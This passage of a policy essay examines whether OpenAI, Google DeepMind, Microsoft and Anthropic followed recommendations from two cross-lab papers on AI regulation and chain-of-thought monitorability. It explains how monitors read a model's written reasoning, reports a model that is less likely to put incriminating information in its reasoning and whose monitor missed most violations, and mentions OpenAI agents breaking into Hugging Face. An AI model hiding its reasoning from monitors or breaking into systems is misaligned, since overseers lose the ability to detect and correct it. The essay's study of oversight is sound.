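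Press accounts of the signatories don't mention Altman either, but his absence didn't mean he was opposed. In a podcast interview on the day of publication, he said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". He may have thought an employee statement should be left to employees, or preferred to let OpenAI respond in its own words.

A company's silence towards reporters is weaker evidence still. According to a CNN report carried by ABC7 Los Angeles, Meta declined to comment on the statement and Google did not immediately respond. The report appeared the morning after the statement was published, so Google's silence may have lasted only a few hours. Meta's refusal is a little more informative because its chief scientist had signed the statement, but Zuckerberg's interview that day is much stronger evidence of Meta's position.

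Companies can also explain a missing signature themselves. Anthropic didn't sign a July open letter in favour of open-weights models, which anyone can download and run. Willison reports that three days later the company published its own position, saying that it had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" but wanted a crackdown on competitors who copy a model's abilities by training on its output at industrial scale. Without that statement, a suspicious reader might have concluded that Anthropic wanted a ban.

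## Whether companies did what their employees' papers recommended

A company may act on a paper without ever commenting on it, so readers can also check what the company is doing a year or two later. Two cross-lab papers are old enough for this: "Frontier AI Regulation" (July 2023) and "Chain of Thought Monitorability" (July 2025).

### A test for follow-through

Checking whether a company did what a paper recommended starts with listing the recommendations that are specific enough to check. An outsider can find out whether a company publishes safety test results with each new model, but not whether it "takes safety seriously". The next step is to establish what each employer was saying and doing before the paper appeared. It is worth recording what the employer did afterwards, and whether it gave the paper as a reason, only once that is known.

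Checking a company's earlier positions is the most important step, but people tend to skip it. Company authors often know their employer's plans. A researcher who knows that her company will publish a safety framework in the autumn may well recommend safety frameworks in the summer. Publication review makes this more likely, because recommendations that the company already intends to follow are the easiest to approve. When the framework comes out, the paper will seem to have caused it.

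A new practice may still have a cause other than the paper, such as a law or a scandal. The same researchers might also have persuaded their managers without writing anything. Comparing employers that had authors on a paper with developers that had none would help. If 60% of the first group adopted a practice and 50% of the second did, the authors' involvement could explain at most the ten-point difference, and probably less, since companies that already favor a practice are more willing to let their staff sign a paper recommending it. There are too few leading AI developers for this comparison to be reliable.

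A company safety policy that credits a paper for a rule would be better evidence. A citation in a company's technical paper shows much less, because researchers cite one another constantly and a footnote shows only that somebody read the earlier paper.

### What "Frontier AI Regulation" asked for

Anderljung and colleagues, who stated in a disclaimer that no employer endorsed the paper, address governments more than companies. They want experts to develop safety standards that could later become law, and regulators to learn what developers are doing through disclosure, audits and whistleblower protection. They also want a way to enforce the standards, with options ranging from voluntary certification through fines to licences. Because OpenAI can't pass laws, it is fairer to judge its response to these proposals by whether it helped or resisted when legislators tried to enact them.

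The paper also lists four minimum standards that a developer could adopt on its own: assessing its models for dangerous capabilities and for how reliably they do what people intend, letting outside experts examine them, basing each release decision on the assessed risk, and monitoring for new risks after release.

Licensing is the boldest proposal, and the authors hedge it heavily. They compare it to drug approval and note that the US also requires permission to test experimental aircraft and registration to handle dangerous pathogens. Developers might need a licence to develop a model as well as to release it, because the model could be stolen before release. But the authors consider licensing justified only for the riskiest activities, where other regulation looks inadequate, and they say that imposing it on the systems of 2023 could burden developers too much. They also warn that regulation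 can strengthen companies that are already powerful. An employer that opposed a licensing bill could therefore argue that it was premature.

Two of the employers had supported licensing before the paper did. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a US Senate subcommittee for an agency to license the most capable models, at a hearing that the paper cites. Microsoft published a policy blueprint the same month that proposed licences for powerful models and for the data centres that run them. Google was less supportive, telling the US Commerce Department that June that it preferred to leave AI to existing regulators, with some central coordination. The paper, which had authors from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, was therefore more cautious about licensing than Altman and more favourable to it than Google.

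Some of the minimum standards were familiar too. Anderljung and colleagues point out that OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, published that March, already judged the model's risks against what people could do without it. They also cite a survey by Schuett and colleagues in which 98% of respondents agreed that developers should assess risks before deployment. Later in July, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among seven companies that promised the White House they would test their models internally and externally before release. Those three and Anthropic also founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research. The paper probably didn't prompt either step, since companies rarely negotiate such things in three weeks.

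### What OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft did next

All three companies now have a written policy that links the release of a model to its risks. OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023, Google DeepMind followed in May 2024 and Microsoft in February 2025. None of them appears to have credited the paper, but OpenAI's measures are close to what it asked for. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires sufficient safeguards before the release of a model with "High" capability in an area such as cybersecurity, and also during development if the capability is "Critical". GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes stricter isolation, encrypted copies of the model and an alignment check that Astra had to pass before staff could use it.

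OpenAI has only partly adopted the outside scrutiny that Anderljung and colleagues recommended. They wanted examiners with enough expertise, access, time and money, whose results would reach the public or a regulator. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. thezvi reproduces Apollo's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may not ask for redactions simply because it dislikes a finding. Apollo can't publish anything it learned only from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it, but if OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so.

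Other events explain these agreements better than a 2023 paper does. ITPro reported in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* that OpenAI was under political pressure after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and that California sued the company the same week. OpenAI linked the agreements to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which it had signed in September. It also had an obvious reason to invite inspectors in, because it had just been sued for losing control of its models. Thezvi maintains that nobody was forcing OpenAI to do this, which is true in law, since the accord is voluntary.

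The record on mandatory reporting is mixed. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers of the most expensive models write safety protocols, hire outside auditors and report incidents to the state. The bill didn't require a licence, and much of it resembled the paper's milder proposals. OpenAI opposed it, arguing that the federal government should make such rules, and Google also objected. Microsoft doesn't appear to have taken a public position in its own name. The governor vetoed the bill.

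Anthropic endorsed the lighter SB 53 in 2025. OpenAI asked the governor to treat a company as compliant if it had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a testing agreement with the federal government. All three employers of the 2023 authors signed the EU code, which includes reporting to regulators. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices fit both sets of rules (OpenAI 2026). But obeying a law is poor evidence that a company wanted it. OpenAI's call for mandatory national safety rules, which Reuters reported in September 2026, is better evidence, but it came after the Hugging Face break-in, when opposing all regulation would have been difficult.

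OpenAI moved further away from licensing than the other companies did. Altman asked senators for a licensing agency in 2023, but in May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". By then, several of the OpenAI employees who co-wrote the 2023 paper had left, including Miles Brundage. Neither the paper nor Altman's 2023 testimony was a reliable guide to OpenAI's long-term policy.

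Anderljung and colleagues also mention stricter practices for later, such as "avoiding large jumps in capabilities between model generations". No company appears to have promised this. Two of the authors, Anton Korinek and Eric Horvitz, signed the September 2026 paper asking governments to consider limits on how fast capabilities grow. They may have turned to governments because companies had not acted voluntarily after three years, but neither has said so.

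### What "Chain of Thought Monitorability" asked for

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) is a better test because it makes requests of developers themselves. A model's chain of thought is the reasoning it writes out before it answers. A second system can read it and flag signs that the model intends to misbehave. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues explain that this works partly because a model of the usual design uses the text as working memory and can't do a long series of reasoning steps without writing some of them down. They warn that new training methods or designs could make the written reasoning harder to read or unnecessary.

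The paper has 41 authors. Eleven list Google DeepMind, six OpenAI, five Anthropic, one Meta and one Amazon. The joint first authors were Tomek Korbak of the UK AI Security Institute and Mikita Balesni of Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each have one of the three senior authors, which looks like deliberate balance. A footnote states that the paper represents the authors' own views "and not necessarily of their affiliated institutions".

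Four more people appear as "expert endorsers": Samuel Bowman of Anthropic, Geoffrey Hinton, John Schulman of Thinking Machines and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence. The footnote about individual views covers only the authors. Because Sutskever runs his company and Schulman is chief scientist at Thinking Machines, a reader might wonder whether the endorsements also came from the companies, though the word "expert" suggests that they were personal.

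Korbak and colleagues ask developers to work out how to measure monitorability, meaning how well an overseer can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning. Once credible measures exist, they want developers to publish the results in their system cards, along with the methods and limitations. They also ask developers to consider the scores when deciding whether to train or release a model.

None of the three requests obliges a developer to keep its models monitorable. The paper gives an example in which a developer knowingly accepts a small loss of monitorability because a training method makes the model much better behaved. It makes no recommendation on whether to show the reasoning to users. Showing it would let users report problems, but might also push companies to make the reasoning "look safe" to avoid legal and reputational trouble, which could make it useless as evidence. A company's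 reviewers would have found little to object to, since a developer can follow all three requests and still release whatever it likes.

The companies were already working on the subject before the joint paper. Five of the six OpenAI authors had published a study of reasoning monitors in March 2025. Four of the five Anthropic authors, along with Bowman and Schulman, had tested whether models mention in their reasoning that they used a hint to answer a question. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so only 25% of the time when it had used one, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). Three of the Google DeepMind authors had released a paper on monitoring about a week before the joint one. The joint paper asked companies to continue research that its authors were already doing, so its request to develop measures is of little use in judging its influence.

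### What the system cards show

Staff at Google DeepMind produced a new measure within months. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) ask a language model to rate a piece of reasoning on whether a person can follow it and whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same answer. Two of the four authors had signed the July paper. The team found that several leading models scored highly, but they stress that their measure doesn't replace tests with models that try to avoid detection.

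OpenAI began publishing results in March 2026, with the system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking. One measure was how often the model could control the form of its own reasoning when instructed to, where a low score is reassuring. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded 0.3% of the time on reasoning 10,000 characters long. OpenAI titled its announcement *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*.

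Six months later, OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models" in the system card for GPT-6 Astra, according to The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"*. OpenAI added that Astra has more control over its reasoning than its predecessor and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Publishing this result counts in favour of OpenAI's reporting, because a company that wanted only good publicity could have dropped the measure once the results turned bad.

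The most systematic evidence comes from Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, who audited what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October 2026. They looked for five things:

- whether qualified outsiders can see the full reasoning and the relevant details of the model's design
- whether people can read the reasoning
- whether it reflects what the model actually computed
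- how much harmful behaviour the company's monitors miss
- how much better a monitor does with the reasoning than with a record of the model's actions alone

All three companies fully disclosed the last of these and partly disclosed the other four. GPT-5.4 Thinking's system card was the first from any developer to include that comparison in a standard release. Anthropic reports how often its models' reasoning is unfaithful and has raised concerns about how well its most powerful models can be monitored. Google DeepMind says that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its earlier models, but that its reasoning is still legible and informative. The companies define and test these properties differently, so readers can't tell whose models are easiest to monitor.

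The audit relies on what companies chose to publish, and its authors did the scoring themselves. It also covers only companies with authors on the 2025 paper, so it can't show whether other developers report less. It excludes Meta, which had one author on the paper.

Korbak and colleagues had asked for methods and limitations as well as results, but a later OpenAI system card disclosed only part of this. The UK AI Security Institute had GPT-6.2 Astra check records of GPT-6 Astra's actions in a simulation. GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. Exame notes that the system card doesn't explain this surprising result or say how many records the comparison used. OpenAI had also temporarily asked the institute to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI's own models, which the institute says made its evaluation less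 effective and harder to compare with others.

### Whether monitorability affected any decision

The request to weigh monitorability in decisions is the hardest to check, because companies rarely publish their reasons for training or releasing a model. OpenAI has revealed the most. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment, and that each model needs a safety review to advance to the next stage. But evaluating monitorability before a decision doesn't show that the results could have changed the decision.

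OpenAI has also tried to protect the reasoning during training. In September 2026 it stated that the automated graders that score a model's work don't see its reasoning, because grading the reasoning could make it a less reliable record. OpenAI has separately disclosed that graders accidentally saw the reasoning during some training of recent models. Redwood Research reviewed that disclosure in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* and mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. Most developers have not publicly described such a rule.

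The obvious test case is Astra, which OpenAI released knowing it was harder to monitor, even though the company calls preserving monitorability "a core goal of the research program". Davies and Bearman conclude that the threat of bad publicity may not be enough to preserve monitorability, and they are probably right. But the release didn't contradict the 2025 paper, which asked developers only to weigh monitorability against other factors. OpenAI could point out that Astra behaves better overall than its predecessor, and that the company added monitoring, which uses considerable computing power, wherever outside customers let Astra use tools.

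The paper suggested that developers who choose a less monitorable design should explain the decision in the system card. According to press reports, Astra has a "looped" design that lets it do more reasoning without writing it down. Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI hasn't categorically confirmed this. If the reports are correct, OpenAI has published the design's effect on monitorability without clearly stating that the design caused it.

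In November 2026 OpenAI published *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, which used two indirect measures, how well models reason without writing anything down and how much control they have over what they write. It concludes that models "will become harder to monitor" through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. One of its senior authors, Jakub Pachocki, had also signed the 2025 paper. Korbak is another author, listed with a note that he did the work while at OpenAI. OpenAI had hired both of the 2025 paper's first authors and another of its authors, Jasmine Wang, before dismissing all three. Hiring a paper's authors may be the most direct way for a company to act on it.

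### The results by company

For each paper, the table covers the companies that had authors on it, and a dash means a company had none. "Done" means the company now follows the recommendation, whether or not the paper influenced it.

| Recommendation | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Microsoft | Anthropic | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2023:** tie each release to assessed risk | Done | Done | Partly done (policy published, little known about its use) | – | – |
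| **2023:** let outside experts examine models | Partly done | Partly done | Unknown | – | – |
| **2023:** support reporting to regulators | Partly done | Partly done | Partly done | – | – |
| **2023:** support licences for the riskiest models | Not done (supported before the paper, opposed in 2025) | Not done | Unknown since 2023 | – | – |
| **2025:** develop measures of monitorability | Done | Done | – | Done | Unknown |
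| **2025:** publish the results in system cards | Partly done | Partly done | – | Partly done | Unknown |
| **2025:** weigh monitorability in decisions | Partly done | Unknown | – | Unknown | Unknown |

The entries marked "Done" concern work that the companies had started before the paper appeared or had good reasons of their own to do. Companies did the least on licensing, which would have let a government stop them from releasing a product. Publishing monitorability results is probably the best candidate for a recommendation that influenced a company, because OpenAI hadn't done this before 2025 and the paper asked for it in specific terms. The Frontier Model Forum published a brief titled "Chain of Thought Monitorability" in January 2026, so the idea had by then spread from individual researchers to a body that the companies fund. However, OpenAI's safety overview for Astra discusses monitorability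 at length without mentioning the paper.

### Promises that companies signed themselves

It is easier to check whether a company kept a promise it made in its own name. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and Meta, agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France in February 2025. Each framework had to set thresholds above which the company would consider a risk intolerable. "In the extreme", the companies would not develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds.

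Anyone could check whether a company had published a framework by the deadline. The five companies named above all had, while several other signatories hadn't. An early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three companies' policies and found conditions for halting development in all of them. The promise not to build a dangerous model is much harder to check, because each company sets its own thresholds and mostly judges for itself whether it has crossed them.

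Companies can also drop commitments they have already made. Since 2023, Anthropic had promised in its safety policy to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models. It dropped that pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic had signed the Seoul commitments, but they leave each company free to revise its framework.

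The withdrawal was at least visible, since journalists could compare the old text with the new one and ask why Anthropic had changed it. Microsoft could have quietly lost interest in licensing after 2023 without breaking any promise.

A company may pause without having pledged to. Anthropic announced the delay to its next model nine months after dropping its pledge to pause. OpenAI says it has paused some internal training and held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. These decisions followed a summer of serious incidents, and fear of another may influence a company more than the wording of its policy.

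In September 2026 Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, informally pledged that the company would match Anthropic's offer to embed independent evaluators with the same access as employees. When OpenAI announced its four agreements two months later, thezvi found that they fell short of the pledge. He also noted that OpenAI cited the White House Accord but not Altman's pledge, and took this as a sign that the company was retreating to the Accord, the weaker of the two commitments.

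One advantage of an employee's paper is that the employer can't revise it, whereas it can rewrite its own safety policy at any time. When Astra came out, Gizmodo reminded readers that Pachocki and several colleagues at OpenAI had signed a 2025 paper calling the monitoring of AI reasoning valuable but "fragile".
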